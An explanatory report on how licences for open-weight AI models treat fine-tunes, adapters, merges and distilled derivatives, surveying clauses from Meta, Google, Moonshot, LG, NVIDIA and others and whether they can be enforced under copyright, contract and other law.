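# How licence restrictions on modified open-weight AI models affect diversity and safety

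## Open-weight models, their derivatives and the licences attached to them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download. These parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training, and the model uses them to compute its outputs. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. Developers publish the weights on repositories, chiefly Hugging Face, with a licence that sets the terms for using, changing and sharing the model. Some licences allow nearly everything, while others forbid modified versions or attach conditions to them. Whether those terms affect the range or safety of the models people build depends on law and engineering as well as on the wording.

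Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones. As AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* explains, a fully open-source project such as OLMo, from the research institute AI2, publishes its training data and training code along with the weights, while most large releases include only the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the account of training data called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software.

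### What a download transfers

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an interface. It can read requests, block some of them, suspend a customer or withdraw the model. AI Central noted that when Anthropic retired two Claude models from its interface in June 2026, every application built on them had to switch models or stop working.

None of those powers extends to a downloaded file. Anyone who has the file can run it on private machines, and the main limit is hardware. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reported in October 2026 that Meta's 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers. A cloud company can also sell access to the model. Webster and Xu's *Kimi's Tightrope* notes that before Moonshot changed its terms in 2026, such a company could download a Kimi model and start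 charging customers with no agreement beyond the licence. The developer cannot recall the copies, and a corrected version reaches only the people who choose to download it. Any refusals the developer trained into the model are in the same file, so users can edit those too. The developer is left mostly with the licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these developers often have no practical means of monitoring later use or correcting it.

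### Ways of making a derivative

A derivative is a model that someone makes from another model's weights. The model it starts from is the base model, and a base model and all its descendants form a model family. A fork is a derivative that someone other than the original developer publishes and maintains. Four techniques produce most derivatives, and they differ considerably in cost and in how much of the original model they preserve.

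Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, such as medical questions or a particular style of drawing. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. The result is a complete file as large as the original, with nearly all the weights changed, most of them only slightly. Memory is the main constraint. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A 27-billion-parameter model therefore needs some 432 gigabytes before any training data is loaded, which requires at least six accelerators with 80 gigabytes each.

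An adapter avoids most of this cost. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer computes with

W′ = W + BA

where B has only r columns and A only r rows (implementations usually add a scaling factor). Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists a layer width of 8,192 for its largest open model. A square matrix of that width has about 67 million entries; with r = 16, B and A together have 262,144, or 0.4% as many. AI Central puts the work at hours on a single high-end graphics processor, a figure that cannot hold for models too large to fit on one. The base weights survive untouched. An adapter is also useless without them, yet its author can publish the small file alone, and that file need not contain a single number from the base model. A licence that regulates copies of the weights may therefore miss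 it, unless the text covers adapters expressly.

Merging combines two or more models of the same architecture, normally ones derived from the same base model. In the simplest case, each new weight is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in two parent models, θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, with λ between 0 and 1. This requires no training or dataset, only arithmetic that an ordinary computer with enough memory can do. Because the merged model derives from both parents, the obligations under both licences in principle apply to it.

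Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 13.5 at 4 bits. That is why Alibaba can say, in eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, that the quantised model runs on a laptop. Simple methods round the original weights without any training, and the model usually behaves much as before. Such repackaging is common. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-tune builds, is the third-largest source of derivatives in a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Any count of derivatives therefore includes many that add little variety.

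Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, without transferring any weights. The two can differ in size and architecture. The student's developer pays for generating the outputs and for training, which can range from a short fine-tune to a much larger run. The teacher does not have to be downloadable. Anthropic and US officials have accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs of Anthropic's closed Fable 5, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*; Chinese officials reject the claim.

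Distillation alone does not make a model a derivative in the sense used above, but some distilled models are also derivatives. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained several small models on the outputs of its own large model but started them from other companies' weights. Chae and colleagues note that these models are subject to both DeepSeek's MIT licence and the terms of their original base models.

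Licences borrowed from software don't make clear what counts as a derivative of a model. Programmers have a fairly settled idea of what it means to modify or link code, but Chae and colleagues point out that a "derivative work" of a model could mean a fine-tune, a distilled model or even the model's outputs. When an earlier Kimi licence appeared, the licensing researcher Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked an Open Source Initiative mailing list whether the licence would cover his own model if he used Kimi only to clean the training data. He found no clear answer in the licence text.

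### Kinds of licence

Permissive licences let anyone use, modify and redistribute a model, commercially or not, as long as they keep the notices. The standard ones, MIT and Apache 2.0, were written for software, while the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW was written for models. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* describes OpenMDW as a single grant of copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights over whatever the publisher releases. Its one unusual term ends those rights for anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright. The chipmaker NVIDIA adopted OpenMDW in May 2026 for future releases in four model families, but the licence's reach is still small. The project's own census, in *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), found 48 groups of releases from 12 groups of publishers.

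Copyleft licences, the best known being the GNU General Public License, also allow modification and sale, but anyone who distributes a modified version must use the same licence and add no further restrictions. This works tolerably for code but badly for models, because nobody can say with confidence which later works must carry the licence.

Non-commercial licences allow research and private experimentation but not business use. The Canadian company Cohere, for instance, releases models under a Creative Commons non-commercial licence and adds a list of forbidden uses.

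Lists of prohibited uses are the defining feature of the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) family. The BigScience research collaboration applied a RAIL licence to its language model BLOOM in 2022, and the image model Stable Diffusion was released under a related licence the same year. OpenRAIL, the more open branch, lets people modify the model and sell the result, but not for the prohibited uses, and the same restrictions apply to modified versions. These licences cannot qualify as open source because the Open Source Definition rules out discrimination against any field of endeavour.

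Company-specific licences are contracts that a developer writes for its own models, usually by combining parts of the other kinds of licence. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires an attribution notice, incorporates an acceptable use policy by reference and sets extra terms for companies above a certain number of monthly users. These licences often cause legal difficulty as much because they are unfamiliar as because they are strict. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that the use restrictions in such licences may be well meant but are hard to interpret.

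A licence is "restrictive" here if it forbids derivatives or attaches conditions beyond notice and attribution. This includes copyleft licences, the RAIL family and most company-specific terms, which otherwise have little in common.

### The current mix

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. The model counts in the last four rows below are calculated from their published totals.

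| Licence | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive (Apache 2.0: 223; MIT: 63; others: 21) | 307 | 61.4% |
| Custom licence with a use policy (Llama, RAIL and similar) | 89 | 17.8% |
| Google's Gemma terms, with a separate use policy | 17 | 3.4% |
| Other explicit licence, such as a modified MIT | 12 | 2.4% |
| No explicit licence | 75 | 15.0% |

The share of models under permissive licences slightly overstates how open the field is. Nearly a fifth of the 500 are Qwen models, mostly under Apache 2.0. Alibaba also publishes a usage policy for them, which neither the licence nor the models' documentation mentions. Chae and colleagues doubt that such a policy is binding.

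The share of models under each type of licence depends on which models are counted. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* covers all of the roughly 2.9 million models on the site, almost 70% of which declare no licence. Among the rest, Apache is about 2.5 times as common as MIT, the OpenRAIL family comes next, and more than two thirds carry a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. RedMonk warns that some declarations are wrong, because people put Apache on models built from Llama, which they have no right to do. In May 2026, Stephen O'Grady of RedMonk surveyed 68 notable releases instead of counting repositories. TechTarget reports that half of the 40 that were not closed fell into a "weights available" category, whose terms may include use restrictions. Part of the difference probably arises because some companies publish many models. Alibaba alone has released more than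 460 Qwen models, so a count of repositories leans towards whatever licence Alibaba prefers for its small ones.

### From research-only release to revenue thresholds

Custom licence terms predate the current boom. Duan lists OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, among the models with a modified MIT licence. The modern history starts in February 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model. According to the software vendor Miraflow, the weights leaked within weeks, and developers began building on them despite the limits on access. In July, Meta released Llama 2 under a custom licence that allowed commercial use. Google took a similar approach with Gemma in 2024.

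Chinese developers' early licences were restrictive too. Zhipu released the first ChatGLM-6B for non-commercial research only, and Alibaba required companies using its 2023 Qwen to apply for permission once they had 100 million monthly users. According to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), both firms later loosened their terms to win users, with Zhipu moving to MIT for GLM-4.5 and Alibaba putting many models under Apache 2.0. DeepSeek replaced its custom agreement with MIT. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss, and Google did the same for Gemma 4, so the table's Gemma row partly describes past policy.

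In 2026 several developers of open-weight models adopted licences that restrict commercial use. In April the Chinese company MiniMax released M2.7 with a ban on commercial use without written permission, so AI Central was already out of date when it wrote in June that permissive licensing was the default and that only Llama kept a custom licence. MiniMax softened its terms that month for M3, requiring a separate agreement for products earning more than $20 million a year. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, released on 27 July, requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to the model as a service if the company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million in twelve months. In August Alibaba set a similar threshold of $50 million for its flagship Qwen3.8-Max. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that Meta, which had kept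 its first Muse Spark model closed in April, returned to large open-weight releases in October with Muse Spark Open and a $20 million threshold of its own.

Restrictive licences have returned mostly for the largest models. Alibaba kept Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, and Meta did the same with the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, as TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* noted. DeepSeek and Zhipu kept the MIT licence even for new releases. Most of the new terms have a financial motive. Hosting companies were earning from models they had not paid to train, and The Indian Express' *Alibaba plans to charge big users of its next open-source AI model* cites an unnamed source who says that Moonshot asks for up to 30% of the revenue. MiniMax gave other reasons for excluding the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea from the licence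 for its video model H3. It cited a copyright suit by Hollywood studios for the United States and unsettled regulation for the others.

Sources disagree about how many firms exceed a $20 million threshold. Webster and Xu call it "comically low" and think that almost every cloud platform reselling models exceeds it. Huxiu's figures show this is less true in China, where the largest independent seller of model access had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025.

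The newer licences restrict derivatives less than the research-only licences of 2023 did. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* licence expressly allows users to fine-tune the model and create derivative works, and its revenue condition applies only when a large host wants to use the model or a derivative commercially. But the licence's definition of a service includes selling fine-tuning to outsiders. Full fine-tuning of Kimi K3 would need about 45 terabytes of accelerator memory by the 16-byte rule, so most people who want to adapt a model of that size will have to rent computing capacity from a host, which may first need Moonshot's agreement.

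A licence clause can affect safety only if it covers the modification in question and developers comply, either willingly or because the licensor can detect a breach and a court will enforce the clause. If enough developers change their plans as a result, the number or variety of derivatives changes. That may alter how much safety varies between derivatives, how likely it is that at least one is dangerous, and how much they tend to fail together. These three quantities need not move in the same direction.

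## What the restrictive clauses say about modified versions

Which modifications a clause covers depends on how the licence defines a derivative, and the definitions differ most over distillation. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which govern Gemma 1 to 3, cover modifications of Gemma, works based on it, and any model made to perform similarly by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs. The definition expressly includes training on synthetic data from Gemma. A student model can therefore be a Gemma derivative even if it contains none of Gemma's weights, as long as its maker wanted it to perform like Gemma. The RAIL licences of 2022 and a share-alike licence from the National University of Singapore (NUS) use much the same wording.

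Other licences define the term more narrowly or not at all. The definition in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License*, for a popular image model, covers modified versions and works based on the model but not the images it generates. The licence separately bans training a new model on those images. NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement (2026) uses the Apache 2.0 definition, which excludes works that "remain separable" from the original, so it might not cover an adapter published without the base weights. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 licence applies its conditions to "derivative works" without defining the term.

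### Limits on making and selling derivatives

Few open-weight licences ban modification outright. The closest common restriction is a Creative Commons licence with a NoDerivatives term, such as the one on UNI, a model for reading pathology slides. Version 4.0 of that licence lets people adapt the work in private but not share the result. If one hospital fine-tuned such a model for its own research, another hospital would have to repeat the work. In 2023 the researchers behind Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from Meta's first LLaMA, got around a similar limit by publishing only the difference between their weights and Meta's. Anyone who already had LLaMA could add that difference to Meta's weights to recover the full model.

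LG Management Development Institute's *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.2*, which applies to the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0, is inconsistent about sharing. One clause grants the right to distribute the model and its derivatives with a copy of the agreement, but the next prohibits "external distribution" without written consent. The prohibition may be meant only for distribution outside research and teaching, but a careful university lawyer would probably ask LG before letting anyone upload a fine-tuned version.

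Non-commercial licences usually let people share modified models but restrict how they can be used. Under the FLUX.1 [dev] licence, anyone can fine-tune the model as a hobby or for research, and companies can test it. Use stops being non-commercial once it brings in direct or indirect payment, serves a revenue-generating activity or affects end users. Even a free public app built on a FLUX fine-tune is therefore outside the licence. Its maker needs a commercial licence from Black Forest Labs, which may refuse or charge for one.

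The same licence allows commercial use of outputs but forbids commercial use of "any data produced by" the model. If an illustrator trains an adapter on her own drawings and sells the resulting prints, one clause permits the sale and the other forbids it. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* only partly resolves this conflict. It no longer treats payment for outputs as a sign of commercial use, but it keeps the ban on commercial use of data produced by the model.

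The effect of a non-commercial clause depends heavily on what other models are available. In September 2024, for example, Alibaba released most sizes of Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0 but put the 3-billion-parameter version under a research licence that requires a separate agreement for commercial use. A company that wanted to sell a fine-tune could use the 1.5-billion or 7-billion version instead, so the clause might only change which model it built on.

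Revenue and user thresholds do not directly affect small developers. Llama's threshold is 700 million monthly users, as The Indian Express noted, and it applies to a company's user count on the date Meta releases the model. A start-up founded later could grow past that number without triggering the clause. The rule targets companies that were already Meta's largest rivals.

Kimi K3's $20 million threshold for companies that sell model access counts revenue from any part of the group's business. A group with $19.5 million from consulting and $0.6 million from hosting models exceeds it, and then needs Moonshot's agreement before using K3 or a derivative for any commercial purpose, not just hosting. Because the test includes affiliates, a small host can also exceed the threshold as soon as a larger company buys it.

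The K3 rule does not cover several uses. Companies can use the model internally if neither its outputs nor its capabilities are available to outsiders, and anyone can use it through Moonshot or a host that Moonshot has certified. Products that embed K3 in a specific feature do not count as model services, nor do interfaces that only relay requests to someone else's model. A carmaker with billions in revenue but no model-hosting business could therefore sell cars with a K3 fine-tune in the dashboard, while a cloud company would need permission to do the same.

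Meta's Muse Spark Open has a similar threshold. According to Financial Express, a company above it must notify Meta and sign a commercial licence before offering access to the model, or outputs from a derivative, through a programming interface. Meta does allow developers to distil smaller models from Muse Spark Open.

Several other licensors restrict distillation. The EXAONE licence bars people from using the model, its derivatives or its outputs to develop or improve models that compete with LG's. Black Forest Labs forbids training a competing model on FLUX images, though it otherwise lets people use the images. Neither licence defines competition. LG makes general-purpose language models, so almost any language model might count as a competitor. The licences for Llama 2 and the first Llama 3 banned using Llama or its outputs to improve any other large language model. In Llama 3.1, Meta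 replaced the ban with a rule that anyone distributing such a model must give it a name starting with "Llama".

The EXAONE licence goes furthest on ownership. It makes all modifications and derivatives LG's exclusive property, whoever made and paid for them, and lets the licensee use them only for research and education. If a laboratory spends a year adapting EXAONE to its own data, LG owns the resulting model under the agreement and can require the laboratory to destroy it. The earlier *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.1* also claimed ownership of the outputs, but version 1.2 drops that claim. Under NVIDIA's Open Model License of October 2025, by contrast, people own the derivatives they make, subject to NVIDIA's rights in the original. LG has since moved away from its earlier terms for at least one major model, the 750-billion-parameter K-EXAONE 2.0, which LG AI Research released under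 Apache 2.0 in July 2026.

### Duties attached to a derivative

Google's terms for Gemma 1 to 3 allow people to modify and sell the models but include a flow-down clause, which requires the maker of a derivative to impose Google's use restrictions on the derivative's users. The maker has to include the restrictions as an enforceable provision in any agreement governing the derivative, tell recipients about them and supply a copy of Google's terms. The terms count hosting as distribution, so a company that sells access to a Gemma fine-tune must meet these requirements even if no customer receives a file.

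That is routine work for a company that already has customer contracts. A hobbyist who uploads a fine-tune to Hugging Face may have no agreement with the people who download it except the licence file. The hobbyist can add terms but cannot replace Google's restrictions with a plain Apache licence, because Apache permits uses that Google prohibits.

Black Forest Labs relies less on the maker of the modified version. The maker passes on a copy of the licence and states that the recipient's rights come directly from Black Forest Labs, so nobody has to draft a new contract at each step. Under either approach, whether the recipient is bound by terms that somebody else wrote is a question of contract and copyright law.

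Flow-down clauses and other use restrictions can cover derivatives that the original developer had no part in making. GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* reported in 2024 on ChatBIT, a chatbot for military work that Chinese university researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, had built from Llama 2. Meta's use policy for Llama prohibits military applications, and the company told Reuters that the researchers had violated it, but the policy did not stop them from building ChatBIT.

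Some licences also restrict what modified models can be called. Anyone who uses MiniMax's materials to create or improve a model and then distributes it must start the model's name with "MiniMax" and display "Built with MiniMax AI" on a related website, interface or document. The *HyperCLOVA X SEED Model License Agreement*, from the South Korean internet company NAVER, extends its naming rule to models trained on outputs, whose names must begin with "HyperCLOVA X". The names of EXAONE derivatives must begin with "EXAONE".

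These rules are easy to follow when a model has only one parent, but they conflict when it has two. If a developer fine-tunes a MiniMax model on HyperCLOVA X outputs and publishes the result, its name has to start with both "MiniMax" and "HyperCLOVA X". The developer would have to get an exemption from one of the companies or stop using one of the models. Naming rules do help with safety, because a visible family name makes it easier to find derivatives that may share a flaw in the base model. A structured record of all the parents would serve that purpose without dictating the first word of the name.

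Some display rules apply only to large products. Willison (2026) traced Moonshot's rule to the Kimi K2 licence of July 2025, where it was the only change to the standard MIT text. The K3 licence keeps the rule alongside the new revenue condition. A commercial product or service that uses the model or a derivative must prominently display "Kimi K3" once it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Duan asked how to count those users when the K2 licence also allowed sublicensing, and the K3 licence leaves this unclear. The display requirement would most harm a vendor that sells unbranded software to other companies, because it would reveal the vendor's supplier.

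Other clauses let the developer change or terminate the licence, so a derivative that complies today may not have a licence next year. LG can amend the EXAONE agreement at any time by posting a new version, and anyone who keeps using the model accepts it. LG can also terminate the licence without cause. The licensee must then destroy every copy of the model and its derivatives, including backups, and certify the destruction in writing. Black Forest Labs can end a FLUX licence at any time by giving notice, and a breach ends it automatically.

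Google can terminate the Gemma terms only after a breach, but termination also requires deleting derivatives. Google reserves the right to restrict violating uses "remotely or otherwise". It has no obvious way to do this on somebody's own machine, though it could ask a hosting company to act. The Kimi K3 licence has no clause for later amendment or termination. A company planning to maintain a medical model for ten years might reasonably prefer K3's commercial conditions to LG's open-ended discretion.

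### Clauses aimed at safety

Most of the terms above protect revenue, brands or the licensor's legal position. Fewer directly address changes to a model's safeguards, and NVIDIA's guardrail clause was among the clearest that did. Under the October 2025 licence, anyone who bypassed, disabled or weakened a safety guardrail in the model automatically lost their rights, unless they had a substantially similar guardrail suited to their own use. A company making a medical assistant, for example, could therefore change how the model discussed drugs if it added suitable protections of its own.

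The clause covered reducing a guardrail's efficacy, even unintentionally. It did not explicitly count trained refusals as a guardrail, though the wording suggests that it did. If so, an ordinary fine-tune that accidentally weakened them could have ended the licence. The clause also had no research exception, so someone who removed the refusals to measure a model's dangerous capabilities faced the same penalty as someone who removed them to sell an unrestricted chatbot.

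NVIDIA's agreement of March 2026 has no such clause. It also drops the reference to the company's trustworthy AI terms and makes the licence irrevocable, except that it ends for anyone who brings certain patent or copyright suits. OpenMDW, which NVIDIA has since adopted for some models, has no guardrail condition either. Models released under the October 2025 licence presumably remain subject to it unless NVIDIA has relicensed them. For new releases, NVIDIA no longer uses its licence to discourage people from removing safeguards.

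Black Forest Labs moved in the opposite direction with version 2.1 of its non-commercial licence. Users of a FLUX model or derivative must either maintain filters against unlawful and infringing content or review outputs for it before sharing them. They must also disclose that an image is AI-generated where the law requires it. Version 2.1 keeps the older FLUX.1 licence's ban on circumventing protections or enabling functions disabled in the model. The filtering duty applies to how people run a derivative rather than how they made it, so a fine-tune with weaker built-in refusals could still comply behind a good filter. This clause therefore leaves more room for modification than NVIDIA's did.

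The first RAIL licences, including the one on Stable Diffusion, required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. This is awkward for anyone who maintains a fork, because a new base model may have different weights throughout, and they would then have to repeat their fine-tuning and testing. It is unclear from the text whether "reasonable efforts" extends that far. If everyone complied, they would also converge on one version and share any new flaw in it. Google's current Gemma terms allow the company to update its models but do not require users to adopt the updates.

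AI2 required reporting instead. Its ImpACT licences, introduced in 2023, sorted releases by risk. People who used Dolma, a large training dataset, had to state their intended use, disclose any derivatives and pass on the same restrictions. AI2 also released its Tülu 2 language models under a low-risk version of the licence. With a reporting requirement, a developer can learn who is building on its work, which a download count does not show. The requirement probably also deters people who want to remain anonymous, some of them for good reasons. AI2 moved Dolma to a standard open data licence in 2024 and uses Apache 2.0 for its OLMo models.

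A licence can also hinder safety work by accident. LG's agreement prohibits attempts to derive the "underlying ideas, algorithms, or structure" of EXAONE except where the law expressly allows them. The ban looks like standard software wording against copying. Read literally, it might also bar a researcher from studying a model's internal workings to find out why a fine-tune became unsafe.

| Clause | Example | Trigger | Demand | Who is most deterred |
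|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared derivatives | Creative Commons NoDerivatives | Publishing a modified version | Keep it private | Maintainers of public forks |
| Non-commercial use | Black Forest Labs, FLUX.1 [dev] | Payment, production use or effects on end users | Get a commercial licence | Small businesses and adapter sellers |
| Revenue threshold | Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | A hosting business in a group with over $20 million in revenue | Sign an agreement before commercial use | Cloud hosts and people who need them for fine-tuning |
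| Limit on training other models | LG Management Development Institute, EXAONE | Using the model or its outputs to improve a competitor | Do not do it | Developers of distilled models |
| Ownership | LG Management Development Institute, EXAONE | Making a derivative | Accept that LG owns it | Organisations with valuable data |
| Flow-down | Google, Gemma 1 to 3 | Sharing or hosting a derivative | Impose Google's use restrictions | Publishers with no user contracts |
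| Naming | NAVER, HyperCLOVA X SEED | Distributing a model trained with it or its outputs | Put its name first | People who combine model families |
| Change and termination | LG Management Development Institute, EXAONE | LG's decision | Accept new terms, or stop and destroy copies | Makers of long-lived products |
| Guardrails | NVIDIA, October 2025 | Weakening a safeguard | Add a similar one or lose the licence | Makers of unrestricted models and some safety researchers |
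| Filtering | Black Forest Labs, FLUX v2.1 | Using the model or a derivative | Filter content or review outputs | Small operators without moderation tools |
| Reporting | AI2's former ImpACT licence | Making a derivative | Disclose it | People who want anonymity |
| Latest version | Early RAIL licences | A new release of the base model | Make reasonable efforts to switch | Maintainers of forks of older versions |

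### Merging a Llama fine-tune with a model trained on Gemma outputs

Suppose a start-up wants to sell a model for drafting contracts. It has fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on legal documents. It also finds a model that answers questions well, which another developer trained on text generated by Gemma 3. The start-up plans to average the two models' weights and sell the result as a download and through an API.

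If the second model also began as the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the two can be merged. If its developer fine-tuned it on Gemma's answers, the merged model contains weights from Llama and none from Gemma. Google's terms can still apply to it, because they cover models trained on synthetic data to perform like Gemma.

The start-up would take on these duties if both sets of terms apply:

1. Supply the Llama licence with the model and include Meta's copyright notice in a "Notice" file. Meta wrote the redistribution clause to cover products and services, including other AI models, so selling a modified version does not avoid it.
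2. Display "Built with Llama" on a related website, interface or document.
3. Begin the model's name with "Llama".
4. Follow Meta's acceptable use policy.
5. Give every recipient a copy of Google's terms, mark the files it has modified and, with the downloadable version, include Google's separate notice.
6. Write Google's use restrictions into its customer agreements and tell customers about them.
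7. Follow Google's prohibited use policy and avoid adding terms that conflict with Google's.
8. Stop using and delete the affected models if either company terminates its licence for a breach.

The start-up can meet all of these duties at once. Meta requires "Llama" in the name and Google requires only a notice, so the two requirements don't conflict. The 700-million-user threshold doesn't apply because the start-up had fewer users than that when Llama 3.2 came out. Neither licence prevents the sale.

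Customers using a model derived from both Meta's and Google's models may do only what both companies' policies allow. Meta's policy rules out use by a military contractor, and Google's rules out sexually explicit chatbots, even where the other company's policy would allow them. Each additional parent model can add duties and remove permitted uses, but it cannot cancel another parent's restrictions.

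The effects of termination are also harder to limit in a merged model. If Google ended the start-up's rights, the start-up could not remove the Gemma-derived part from the averaged weights. It could merge its own Llama fine-tune with a different model, but only if it had kept the original file.

Duties 5 to 8 may not all apply. Google claims no rights in Gemma's outputs and expressly excludes them from its definition of a derivative, so the flow-down clause does not require someone who publishes a dataset of Gemma's answers to attach the terms. A model trained on those answers can still count as a derivative if its developer wanted it to perform like Gemma. But the developer may have found the data without any notice and wanted only a better question-answering model. To tell whether the duties apply, the start-up, one step further down the chain, would need to know where the data came from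 and why the developer used it. Even then, it is uncertain whether Google could hold the start-up to terms it never saw.

Different training data could make the sale impossible. If the data included HyperCLOVA X outputs, the model's name would have to begin with both "HyperCLOVA X" and "Llama". If it included EXAONE outputs, LG's ban on commercial use would apply. A developer choosing between models may not learn of these restrictions from performance scores, and merging models takes far less time than tracing every dataset behind them.

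If the answers had come from Gemma 4, the start-up would have much less to do. Google released that model under Apache 2.0 on 2 April 2026, and Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) says the change gives developers clarity without making them "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Apache has no clause that treats a model as a derivative because it was trained on another model's outputs. The merged model would contain no Gemma weights, so the start-up would probably have only the Llama duties.

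It could also merge two fine-tunes of Gemma 4 instead of using Llama. It would have to include the Apache licence, mark modified files and retain the relevant notices. It could choose the model's name, as long as it did not misuse Google's trademarks, and sell the model under additional terms of its own. The Apache licence imposes no use policy, and its copyright grant is irrevocable, but its patent grant ends for anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent.

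Unlike the older Gemma terms, the Apache licence that Google chose for Gemma 4 does not forbid harmful but lawful uses or require fine-tuners to pass that prohibition on. The older terms still govern Gemma 1 to 3, which had more than 100,000 variants by the time Gemma 4 appeared. If a developer fine-tunes Gemma 4 on Gemma 3 outputs to make it perform like Gemma 3, the older restrictions could therefore apply to the resulting model.

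## Whether the clauses can be enforced in law

The start-up in the merger example never agreed to Google's terms for Gemma. To stop the sale, Google would have to show either that the start-up had accepted a contract or that Google held a right, such as copyright, that applies even to people who have no contract with it. Licensors have five main legal grounds for suing, and each applies to different people.

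| Route | What the licensor must prove | Whom it reaches | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the weights | A protected work, and copying or adaptation outside the licence | Anyone who copies the weights | Injunction and damages |
| Contract | Notice, acceptance, breach and loss | People who accepted the terms | Damages, sometimes an injunction |
| Trade secret | Secrecy, reasonable precautions and improper acquisition, use or disclosure | People who leak or misuse unpublished material | Injunction and damages |
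| EU database right | Substantial investment in a database, and reuse of a substantial part | Anyone in the EU who extracts or republishes it | Injunction and damages |
| Trademark | A valid mark and confusing use in trade | Anyone who trades under the name | Order to drop the name, and damages |

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that most of these claims would be hard to win in the United States. As of December 2024, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its model terms. Chae and colleagues (2026) found no settled precedent on copyright in model weights. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, wrote that courts had not yet examined the contract terms AI companies use to control what their systems learn. Predictions about model licences therefore rest mostly on older cases about software, databases and websites.

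### Copyright in the weights

Copyright would be the most useful basis for enforcement because it doesn't depend on the user's agreement. A licence permits something that copyright otherwise forbids, and people who break its conditions lose that permission, even if they never read the licence. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court accepted this reasoning for an open-source software licence.

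The reasoning fails if the developer has no copyright in the weights, which Henderson and Lemley think is likely. The US Copyright Office requires a human to have had creative control over a work and formed its expressive elements. A developer chooses the data, the architecture and the training method, but an optimisation algorithm sets the billions of weights. The Office has compared people who write prompts to clients instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley apply the same comparison to developers who train models.

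A federal appeals court confirmed the human-author requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*. The owner of the picture in that case named a machine as its only author, so a developer could still argue that its staff's choices shaped the weights. Some scholars also dispute the requirement itself. Matt Blaszczyk of the University of Michigan said in an interview that the Copyright Office's emphasis on human authorship lacks a basis in law (Robertson, 2025, *Matt Blaszczyk takes on copyright's human authorship requirement in age of AI*).

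The other objection is that weights are functional, and a more creative training process would not remove it. US copyright excludes systems and methods of operation. McCabe traces this rule to *Baker v. Selden*, a nineteenth-century case in which the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about bookkeeping did not cover the bookkeeping system. Weights determine how a computer turns an input into an output, and nobody reads them for their expression. Chambers and Partners' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* also describes weights as unlikely to qualify for copyright, and bare numbers as unlikely to be patentable.

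Developers could reply that object code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs, is also functional and unreadable, yet US courts have protected it since *Apple v. Franklin* in 1983. They could also point out that someone who re-uploads a model copies the entire file, whereas the defendants in many software cases copied only an interface or a menu. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler produces object code from source code a programmer wrote, and that weights have no such human-written original. This seems the better view of a base model, though a judge impressed by the cost of training might find the comparison with software persuasive.

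A developer could instead base a copyright claim on its selection of training data, since US law protects an original selection of facts even when it does not protect the facts. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a selection consisting of nearly everything a web crawler can reach is creative enough. A small, hand-picked dataset gives its owner a better argument. If an illustrator trains an adapter on forty of her own drawings and the adapter can reproduce them, her copyright in the drawings might extend to copies of the adapter. She would then have a stronger claim over the adapter than the base model's developer has over the base model. Large developers are unlikely to argue that their weights store protected works, because authors and publishers are suing them on that theory.

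The inference code, which runs the model, probably qualifies for copyright. That gives the licensor little control, because users can load the same weights with other software.

The answers may differ outside the United States. British law recognises some computer-generated works and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. Smith's post to an Open Source Initiative mailing list, *Notice requirement for model output* (2025), cites Britain in suggesting that licence conditions on AI outputs might bind in some countries. A developer could try the same argument for weights. EU law is less promising, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that expression dictated by technical function is not original. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (2024) describes this as harder to overcome than the doubts about authorship.

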